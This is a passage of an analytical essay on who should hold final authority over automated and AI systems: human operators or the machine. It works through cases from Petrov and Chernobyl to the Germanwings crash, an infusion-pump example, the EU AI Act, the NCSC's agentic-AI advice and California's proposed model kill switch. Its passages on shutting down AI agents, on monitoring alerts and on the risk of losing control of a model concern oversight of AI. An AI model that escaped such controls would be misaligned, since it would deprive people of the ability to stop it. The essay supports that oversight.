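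At Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the danger came from the reactor's operators. To complete a test, they withdrew most of the control rods, which broke a safety limit, and disabled two automatic shutdown circuits before the reactor exploded.

Maggetti then changes one detail in each story. In the 1983 story, an AI system with authority to retaliate by itself replaces Petrov and relies on the satellite data. In the 1986 story, an AI system repeatedly warns the operators but cannot shut down the reactor, and they silence it. He concludes that final authority should depend on which error would be worse. A person should have it if the worse error is a *false positive* (acting when there is no danger), and the machine should have it if the worse error is a *false negative* (failing to act when the danger is real).

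He recommends different safeguards for each case. A missile warning system should need confirmation from an independent source, show how uncertain it is and guarantee people a minimum time to think. A reactor should have a shutdown that its operators cannot override, with limits that they can change only under the regulator's supervision. Disabling the shutdown, if allowed at all, should require two independent officials and immediate notice to the regulator.

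The stories are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the AI systems in them are invented and behave as the argument requires. Maggetti checked their plausibility by asking three chatbots a one-line question about each, which is not much of an independent test. An AI system could also have flagged five missiles as too few for a real attack, if its designers had thought of it. Petrov's duty was to report the alarm, so his superiors would still have had to decide on a response.

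At Chernobyl, even an automatic shutdown that operators could not override might have failed. International experts concluded in 1992 that the emergency shutdown itself may have triggered the final power surge, because the rods at first increased the reaction as they entered the core. An automatic system would have had to act much earlier. Such a system should therefore have final authority only if its intervention is safe in the conditions at the time.

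### Two tests from aviation

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit on the way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked the door, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and flew the Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The descent took about ten minutes, and near the end an alarm warned him to pull up. He could have stopped the descent, knew what was happening and was in control of his own actions, but he intended to crash.

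For this flight, the costlier-error rule clearly favours giving a machine final control, because wrongly blocking a descent would have been a nuisance, while failing to block this one killed 150 people. But the machine would have worked only if no pilot could switch it off, and pilots sometimes have to fly towards the ground in an unusual place. A crew that has lost both engines, for example, may need to land in a river.

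The cockpit door also shows how a measure against one error can cause another. Airlines reinforced these doors after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and on the Germanwings flight the door prevented the captain from getting back in.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters in 2014, is a more encouraging case. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't responded, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived faster than the speed of sound until the system pulled it up, and he survived. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving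 more than ten pilots.

The ground-collision avoidance system has three aims, in order of priority: to do no harm, not to get in the pilot's way, and to prevent collisions. It therefore waits until the last moment at which it can still avoid the ground, when a capable pilot would already have acted, so needless pull-ups are rare and brief. The rule of assigning authority to avoid the worse error gives it to the machine here, but the rule works so well because the designers made needless pull-ups nearly harmless. The system protects a pilot who has fainted or lost their bearings, but because pilots can override it, it could not have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, who crashed his plane deliberately.

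The system's total effect on safety could be smaller than the number of lives saved suggests, because some pilots may fly closer to the ground when they have it. Investigators can identify the flights on which the system pulled the aircraft up just before it would have crashed, but they are less likely to know whether the system has changed how pilots fly.

### When both errors are costly

Maggetti puts flight control among the systems in which failing to act is the worse error. That was true of the Germanwings flight, but on the two Boeing 737 MAX flights the automation acted when it did not need to, and 346 people died. Both errors can occur on the same aircraft, so regulators cannot decide who has final authority from the type of system alone. Maggetti accepts that in practice people have to deal with both errors at once. He calls his rule a heuristic and considers who gets authority to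 be partly a political choice.

The rule also leaves out how often each error happens. Suppose the infusion controller's alarm sounds 1,000 times, and 100 of these alarms are for real overdoses. The hospital has to choose between two designs:

- *Automatic switch*: the pump goes to the doctor's preset rate at every alarm. This stops all 100 overdoses, but it also takes 900 patients off a rate that was right for them. If the preset rate seriously injures one in 100 of those patients, there will be 9 injuries.
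- *Nurse decides*: the nurse recognises every false alarm but responds too late to 5% of the real ones. There will be 5 injuries.

If all of the injuries are equally severe, the nurse should decide. But if the alarm sounds two minutes later, 18% of the nurse's responses come too late, as calculated earlier. Leaving the decision to the nurse then leads to 18 injuries, and the automatic switch is better as long as it still acts in time. The harm from each kind of error hasn't changed, so a rule based only on which error is more harmful would select the same design in both cases and be wrong in one.

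The hospital can give different parties the final say over different decisions. The timed fallback switches the pump only if an alarm goes unanswered, so a nurse who responds can decide what to do, and the patient is still protected if nobody does. The hospital can also set a fixed upper limit on the rate for both the nurse and the software, and require two people to exceed it. The nurse would then have full authority over ordinary doses but could not give a gross overdose alone, whether by mistake or on purpose. However, this would delay treatment for the rare patient who urgently needs more than the limit when only one person is nearby.

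### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act leans towards human authority. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
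- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The provider must build the necessary measures into the system or identify ones for the deployer to take. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. For the infusion controller, the manufacturer would have to supply a working manual control, and the hospital would have to provide nurses who know how to use it and have the authority to do so.

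Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these duties, except fitting intentions, which the law hardly addresses. They criticise Article 14 as a loose collection that mixes a concrete stop button with a vague demand for understanding. It mentions automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases. It also requires people to understand a system's output but doesn't mention its input. This matters for the controller because a nurse who interprets every dose correctly will still miss a drifting sensor.

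Article 14 requires that people be able to override an AI system, but the words "appropriate and proportionate" leave some room for a shutdown that no operator can override, such as the one Maggetti proposes for reactors. A manufacturer could also avoid any conflict by building the shutdown as a simple guard without AI, since Article 14 is about the AI system's output.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties, as the National Law Review reported. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. If the controller counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, the duties apply to it from 2 August 2028.

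### Emergency shut-offs

AI agents that act through many connected services are harder to stop than a pump. After several incidents in the summer of 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August, ahead of formal guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC wants organisations to name who is responsible for an agent's operations, monitor riskier activity in real time and be able to halt it immediately. This may include cutting the agent's access to the network and to the computers that run its model. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* describes the aim as ensuring that an organisation can always "pull the plug".

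In May, the NCSC advised organisations that, before deploying an agent, they should decide who can stop it. It added that an agent is not ready if they cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In an August statement, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned against relying only on detecting incidents after they happen.

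An opinion article in Gulf News says that a provider that can stop its own service may not be able to stop copies of the model that other organisations run. The article also describes OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being called that the alert is false. Like the infusion pump's timed fallback, this rule makes stopping the default when nobody can show that continuing is safe. Half an hour may still be too long to leave a fast agent running, so the company also needs limits on what an agent can do in that time.

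California is considering whether the state should be able to order a shutdown of advanced AI models. In an executive order signed on 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials and outside experts to study an emergency "kill switch" for the most advanced models. The order did not require companies to install one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely.

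The resulting report, published in November, recommends that large developers show they can shut down their models in an emergency. The state could intervene if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. The state's order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, lift the order when the danger has passed and investigate afterwards. These proposals are not binding unless the state legislature passes them.

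The proposal lets officials stop a model before judges review the decision, on the assumption that a late shutdown is worse than a needless one. That is plausible when a catastrophe is imminent, but a needless shutdown could also do serious harm if hospitals or power companies depended on the model. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure would help only if officials knew who those users were and could either keep their service running or give them time to switch to a manual fallback.

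## Whether passing both tests makes a system safe

Suppose a hospital has a good estimate of how often the illustrative infusion controller goes wrong, and nurses who can usually correct it. The hospital still has to decide whether the controller is safe enough to use. One argument for demanding both assessability and recoverability runs:

1. The hospital may use the controller only if it knows that the risk is acceptable.
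2. To know this, it must assess the risk.
3. Any assessment may be wrong.
4. The hospital must therefore be able to recover from the harm that a wrong assessment would cause.

### Does the argument work?

The requirement to *know* that the risk is acceptable is too strict. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers in the space shuttle Challenger case had no large statistical trials to draw on. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and people have to work with them whenever doing nothing is just one option among others. The hospital is in that position, because its patients need the drug tonight whether a nurse or the controller sets the rate. It needs only good reason to believe that the risk is acceptable.

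The hospital does need some kind of assessment, since without one it would only be luck if the controller turned out to be safe. But the assessment need not count failures. If the pump's syringe held too little of the drug to hurt an adult, nobody would have to know how often the software sets the rate too high. Engineers call this *inherently safe design*. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles of safety engineering into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves (such as extra strength), safe failure and procedural safeguards.

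That any assessment may be wrong is hard to deny, and the effect can be large. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given". If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the result is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. An error could also mean that the true risk is lower, but there is hardly any room below one in a billion.

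Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also infer from hospital studies that about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose, even though staff try hard to avoid errors. They advise checking the theory, the model and the calculation separately. For the controller, faults might not occur at a constant rate, the trial patients might differ from the ward's, or somebody might confuse minutes with hours.

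Suppose the hospital's assessment puts serious injuries at 5 per million hours, half its target of 10. If there is a 1% chance that the assessment is badly wrong and the true rate is 1,000 per million hours, the expected rate is

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 15 per million hours

and the controller misses the target.

This doesn't mean that the harm must be recoverable. Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces the chance of an undetected flaw, and that people can accept the remaining doubt if it is small enough for the stakes. But recovery has the advantage that it can work against causes nobody has thought of. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink it. The encyclopedia article *Safety Engineering* describes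 such measures as protection against uncertainty rather than risk. According to *Safe Design*, a major lesson of the Titanic is that better early barriers, such as watertight compartments, do not justify having fewer lifeboats.

The hospital can also recover from its decision. If the controller injured one patient per 1,000 hours at each bed, there would be an injury about every 33 hours across thirty beds. The staff might stop using it within a week, after about five injuries. Those five patients may never recover, but later patients would be spared. Operators can correct a mistaken assessment in this way only if the harm comes in many separate events, each small compared with the total at stake.

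A more defensible conclusion is that the less recoverable a harm is, the stronger the assessment has to be.

### Combining the tests on the infusion controller

A trial of 30,000 hours without a dangerous fault supports a bound of one fault per 10,000 hours, or 100 per million. When the hospital first set its target, it counted every fault as an injury. If nurses in fact respond too late to only 5% of faults, the bound on injuries is

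100 × 5% = 5 per million hours

which is within the target of 10. If the alarm sounds two minutes late and 18% of responses fail, the bound is 18 and the controller misses the target, although its software is the same.

The hospital can also start from the target and work out how much testing it needs. By the rule of three:

| Recoveries that fail | Highest acceptable fault rate | Fault-free hours needed | Time with thirty beds |
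|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 per 5,000 hours | 15,000 | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 1 per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 6 weeks |
| 18% | 1 per 18,000 hours | 54,000 | 11 weeks |
| 50% | 1 per 50,000 hours | 150,000 | 7 months |
| 100% | 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 14 months |

Better recovery therefore saves a great deal of testing, but the hospital has to assess the recovery too. Suppose instructors stage a sensor fault and time the nurse's response. If nurses failed in 5% of such drills, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be

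0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

If 59 drills produce no failures, they support the claim, at 95% confidence, that at most 5% of recoveries fail. If a nurse fails one drill, the hospital needs 93 drills in total to support the same claim.

As with the trial of the controller, the nurses must be much better than the bound to have a good chance of passing. If they really fail 1% of the time, they have only a 55% chance of completing 59 drills without a failure. The hospital could settle for a bound of 10%, which just meets the target and requires 29 drills without a failure.

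The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence. The method behind each gives a wrong bound at most 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%. To have 95% confidence in both, the hospital would have to establish each at 97.5%, which takes about 36,900 fault-free hours and 72 successful drills.

### When the multiplication fails

The product is correct only if the 5% applies to the faults the controller will actually have. Drills are often easier than real faults, especially if the nurse expects a test. They may also leave out part of the problem, as Boeing's tests of MCAS did.

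A single cause may also disable both the controller and the rescue. Suppose 10% of dangerous faults come from a drifting sensor that also keeps the alarm silent, so that nobody corrects them in time. Nurses still miss 5% of the rest. The share of failed recoveries is then

10% + 90% × 5% = 14.5%

which gives 14.5 injuries per million hours and breaks the target. The hospital could pass 59 drills without discovering this if the instructors always triggered the alarm themselves.

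*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses a similar multiplication to defend imperfect AI assistants in laboratories. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an assistant spots 70%, and their misses are independent, both miss only 20% × 30% = 6%. But if the assistant overlooks everything the researcher overlooks, both miss 20% and the assistant adds nothing. Radpour recognises that shared errors are the most dangerous case, but expects an AI adviser's errors to be largely unrelated to human lapses. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt this, because people with an aid noticed far fewer of the events the aid missed than people without one.

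The controller's fault rate and the nurses' ability to correct faults can also influence each other over the years. If engineers halve the fault rate but nurses lose so much practice that the share of faults they fail to correct doubles, patients are no safer than before.

### A formula for automation risk

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a Bayesian framework built on a similar product:

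expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

F is a system failure, H is harm, A is the level of automation from 0 to 1, and E[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs. For the infusion controller, P(F) corresponds to the rate of dangerous faults and P(H | F, A) to the share of recoveries that fail. The hospital leaves severity out of its calculation because it counts only serious injuries.

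Srivastava and Sah set A to the highest of three scores, which measure how much the system decides by itself, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect its failures. A good stop button therefore doesn't lower A if nobody notices that the system has failed.

In an invented example, a bank's AI system handles 1,000 loan applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each failure that takes effect costs the bank $50,000. If 85% of the failures take effect, the bank loses $1.275 million a month. If human reviewers let only 15% through, it loses $225,000. The review would therefore save $1.05 million a month, well above its $100,000 cost.

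Under the framework, better software also prevents more injuries when people are worse at recovering from its mistakes. Halving the controller's fault rate prevents 9 injuries per million hours when 18% of the nurses' recoveries fail, but only 2.5 when 5% fail. Srivastava and Sah conclude that organisations spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight, but they offer no data on this spending.

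Some of their assumptions don't fit the controller. They assume that harm occurs only after a failure, but the controller can endanger a patient while working as designed. They also prove that P(H | F, A) equals the chance that a failed output takes effect, but the proof assumes that every failed output that takes effect causes harm. That is reasonable for a payment nobody can recall, but not for the controller. Every dangerous infusion rate takes effect, and the nurse usually prevents the injury afterwards, so the theorem would give a probability of 1 instead of 0.05. Finally, they assume that the chance of failure doesn't depend on the level of automation, though they admit this may be false if, for instance, a company tests highly automated systems more rigorously.

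Their Knight Capital example shows how easily such a formula can produce false precision. They put the loss at $440 million, the chance that a failure would cause harm at 0.9 and the maximum exposure at $500 million. From these figures they infer a 98% chance of failure for each deployment. But the calculation requires the average loss across deployments, and they used the loss from a single one. With the regulator's figure of more than $460 million, the same calculation gives a probability above 1, which is impossible.

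Srivastava and Sah leave empirical testing to later work, for which they want data on more than 500 incidents. The formula also has no term for the chance that its inputs are wrong, so it would need Ord and colleagues' correction when the estimated risk is very low.

### Objections to relying on the two tests

A system can pass both tests and still be unsafe, because a well-understood risk can still be too high. Suppose twenty years of records show that an old dosing program has a dangerous fault every 100 hours, and that nurses correct 95% of them. The program does well on both tests, but it causes 500 serious injuries per million hours, fifty times the hospital's target. Somebody therefore also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

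In the 2021 German paper *Criticality of AI systems in their respective application contexts*, Heesen, Müller-Quade, Wrobel and their co-authors use criteria related to assessability and recoverability. They judge how critical an AI system is by how much harm it could do and how much room people have to act, for example by switching off some of its functions. They similarly call this assessment necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness.

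Recoverability is not strictly necessary either. People accept airbags, although a driver can do nothing when one inflates without a crash, and they fly in aircraft that cannot land if a wing breaks off. Engineers justify relying on wings by assessing them thoroughly. They understand the materials, design each wing to bear one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, test it on the ground and inspect it for cracks. A learned dosing model has no comparable safety margin, because nobody can say how far a given patient's data are from an input that would produce a dangerous dose.

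Another objection is that an operator can recover from errors that do lasting harm to other people. An insurer that wrongly rejects claims might know its error rate and correct its accounts within a month, while some of the people it rejected have already lost their homes. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow describes a reinsurance company that made more money from moving premiums between currencies than from insurance. It reduced its number of property inspectors and encouraged those who remained to accept overly risky properties. The financial gains more than covered the extra claims, but the public suffered more fires and explosions. Perrow calls this the "socialization of risk".

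An average can hide the same problem inside a hospital, for example if nearly all the injuries are to patients with an internal bleed. A review of a book on risk for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that the least acceptable technologies are those that benefit many people but concentrate the harm on a few. The hospital can apply both tests to each group of patients and, as Habli proposes, give the patients a say in what counts as acceptable.

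Refusing to automate also has risks. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky argues that avoiding change can be dangerous and that learning to recover from errors is usually better than trying to prevent them all. Suppose nurses who set the rate by hand cause 20 serious injuries per million hours. A controller that causes 18 misses the target of 10, but rejecting it would mean two more injuries per million hours. The hospital should therefore compare the controller with the care it would replace and with any better alternatives the hospital could afford.

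This comparison is fair only if the two figures are equally reliable. The 20 comes from long experience and the 18 partly from a few dozen drills, so a small difference between them is weak evidence. The hospital can start with a few beds and stop if the results are bad. Wildavsky himself accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and a small trial may be impossible in those cases.

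Someone might also object that requiring recoverability would forbid nearly any new technology, since people can imagine it causing a catastrophe. Philosophers call a related problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which a huge claimed harm dominates a decision however improbable it is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply depends on those claims being credible, so the hospital should ask for some evidence that a catastrophe could happen before it requires a way to recover from it.

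### Complexity and coupling

Perrow developed his theory of *normal accidents* after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Staff could easily have handled any one of the four failures that coincided, but together the failures misled the operators, who made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted.

Perrow classifies systems by two properties. A system is *complex* if failures in different parts can interact in ways that nobody anticipated. It is *tightly coupled* if it has little slack, so staff cannot delay a step, change the order or substitute another method. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow expects any system that is both complex and tightly coupled to have a serious accident eventually,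 however hard people try to prevent one. If that accident could be catastrophic, he wants society to abandon the system, scale it back sharply or redesign it.

Complexity mainly reduces assessability, because assessors cannot list interactions that nobody anticipates. It also makes recovery harder by slowing diagnosis, as the operators at Three Mile Island found. Tight coupling mainly reduces recoverability, because it leaves people little time and few alternatives. Perrow adds that an organisation can hardly meet the demands of both, since tight coupling requires fast central decisions while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the trouble.

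Perrow attributes some disasters, including Challenger, Chernobyl and the gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, to avoidable mistakes rather than classing them as normal accidents. He also cites a US government estimate that 17 domestic chemical releases over 20 years could have been as catastrophic as Bhopal. None was, because some other condition was missing, such as a large population nearby. A record without disasters may therefore reflect luck as well as good recovery.

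Dulac and colleagues consider Perrow too pessimistic. They agree that back-up equipment makes a system more complex and can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the links between parts. Air traffic controllers loosen these links by keeping aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

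*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports Maas's argument that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex, opaque and fast, and because their designers have competing aims and race against rivals. Williams and Yampolskiy expect more such accidents as AI components make systems harder for operators to understand. These arguments are general, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI requires an account of the interactions involved.

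For the infusion controller, such an account might begin with the drifting sensor that misleads the software, the alarm and the nurse at once. A page on Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* from AHRQ, a US government agency, suggests that many health care organisations are complex but only hospitals are tightly coupled. A second sensor and a preset fallback rate would loosen the coupling, as long as they don't share a cause of failure with the controller.

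### Four systems compared

The tests give quite different results for four systems:

| System | How well can operators assess it? | How well can they recover? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger lift | Very well, from simple parts and long records | Usually well, because the lift can stop and wait | Acceptable for public use without an attendant |
| Automated car without a driver | Fairly well for common crashes, poorly for rare deaths | Often by stopping, but seldom in the last second | Defensible under narrow operating conditions |
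| AI agent with write access to company systems | Poorly for new tasks and after model changes | Well for backed-up data, badly for leaked secrets | Defensible if the company limits it to reversible actions |
| AI that interprets nuclear warnings | Very poorly, because there are no real attacks to test it on | For minutes before a launch, and not at all afterwards | Unacceptable as the main basis for a launch decision |

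A *passenger lift* usually hangs from several ropes. If it descends too fast, a mechanical device clamps it to the guide rails. Engineers can test each part and predict how the parts interact. Passengers in a stationary lift are normally safe until a technician arrives, unless there is a fire or one of them has a heart attack. A lift also makes almost no decisions, so the long record of lifts is a good guide to how they will perform in new buildings.

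An *automated car* meets far more varied situations. Its developers can assess minor crashes from a modest amount of driving, but they need hundreds of millions of miles to learn much about the risk of deaths. The car can often reach a safe state by pulling over, but that doesn't help if another vehicle swerves into its path. A company can take its cars off the road, as Cruise did with all its driverless cars after the October 2023 accident in San Francisco, but this doesn't undo the harm to people already hurt. The case for driverless cars is therefore strongest when a company starts with few cars on well-mapped roads, reports every crash and expands only as the evidence grows.

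An AI agent that can change a company's records may take many steps before anyone checks its work. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, about 39% of 50-step tasks will contain at least one error. Srivastava and Sah warn that failures can compound over several actions, which raises the chance and severity of harm. They recommend human approval at particular steps and automatic circuit breakers that interrupt the agent when something looks abnormal.

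The judgement about the agent depends mostly on its permissions. A company that lets it edit a copy of a database, and has an employee approve the changes before they go live, can tolerate weak evidence about its behaviour. If the agent can also send emails, delete backups or read customers' secrets, the company needs much better evidence, which the incidents of July 2026 suggest is hard to get.

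### Limits for AI in nuclear warning

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of harm from which nobody can recover. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, says that no serious proposal would let a computer decide to launch them. Systems that inform the decision are harder cases. In November 1979, a training tape in an operational US warning computer caused a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape's data for a real attack, because a realistic tape reproduces exactly what the sensors would report in one. Recognizing the false alarm required someone to look beyond the data, as Petrov did in 1983.

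Lin proposes five principles:

- Humans remain the most important element in nuclear command and control.
- The risks of AI depend on a country's whole nuclear posture, such as whether it plans to launch missiles before incoming weapons hit them.
- International agreements to limit AI in this field are unlikely, because countries cannot verify what software the others run.
- Each country can reduce the risks from its own use of AI.
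- AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by helping to check who may have access to the weapons.

For countries that want to limit their own risks, Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less dangerous. Two mainly help assessment: companies already use something similar, and people can check the output against a clear right answer. Three mainly help recovery: people have time to review the output, the rest of the system works without the AI, and independent safeguards can limit the worst consequences. The remaining condition is low stakes. Lin thinks a use makes more sense the more conditions it meets, but doesn't combine them into a score. Predicting when a missile part will need replacement meets most of the conditions, while judging within minutes whether an attack is under way meets few.

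Lin considers promises to keep a human "in the loop" too vague, because a leader whose only information comes from an AI system has no independent basis for a decision. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, agree that such promises are inadequate and propose that countries set a numerical limit, for example by keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. They base this on nuclear power regulation. In 1986, the US regulator limited the risk of a large release of radioactive material to 1 in 1,000,000 per year of reactor operation.

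To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an *event tree*, which follows a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose an AI system reports a non-existent attack once a year. An automatic cross-check misses 1 in 100 of these reports, the operators miss 1 in 100 of those that get through, and leaders act on 1 in 100 of the rest. The chance of an accidental launch is then

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000 a year

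or ten times the proposed limit. If the cross-check uses the same false data, as it might have with the training tape, it catches nothing and the chance rises to 1 in 10,000.

Nobody could confirm from experience that the system meets the limit, because the rule of three would require 30 million years without an accidental launch. The analysis may also be wrong. If the chance that it is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of a launch in that case is one in a thousand per year, the possible flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million per year. A calculated risk below the limit would therefore be weak evidence that the real risk is that low.

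The limit would still be useful for rejecting designs, since a system that exceeds it even on favourable assumptions is clearly too dangerous. Saltini and Pan concede that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would be worthwhile anyway, because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough. They also want to keep several layers of safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. But their proposal still faces Lin's problem of verification, because a rival would have to trust a calculation about secret systems.

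Automation could also make a nuclear crisis safer. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note that nuclear operations have used rule-based automation for decades, and that well-designed systems could process information faster and give leaders more time to decide. A country would gain from this only if its leaders used the extra time to check the warning against an independent source. Horowitz and colleagues expect the riskiest forms of automation to appeal most to countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate, and those countries may also feel least able to wait for a second source.
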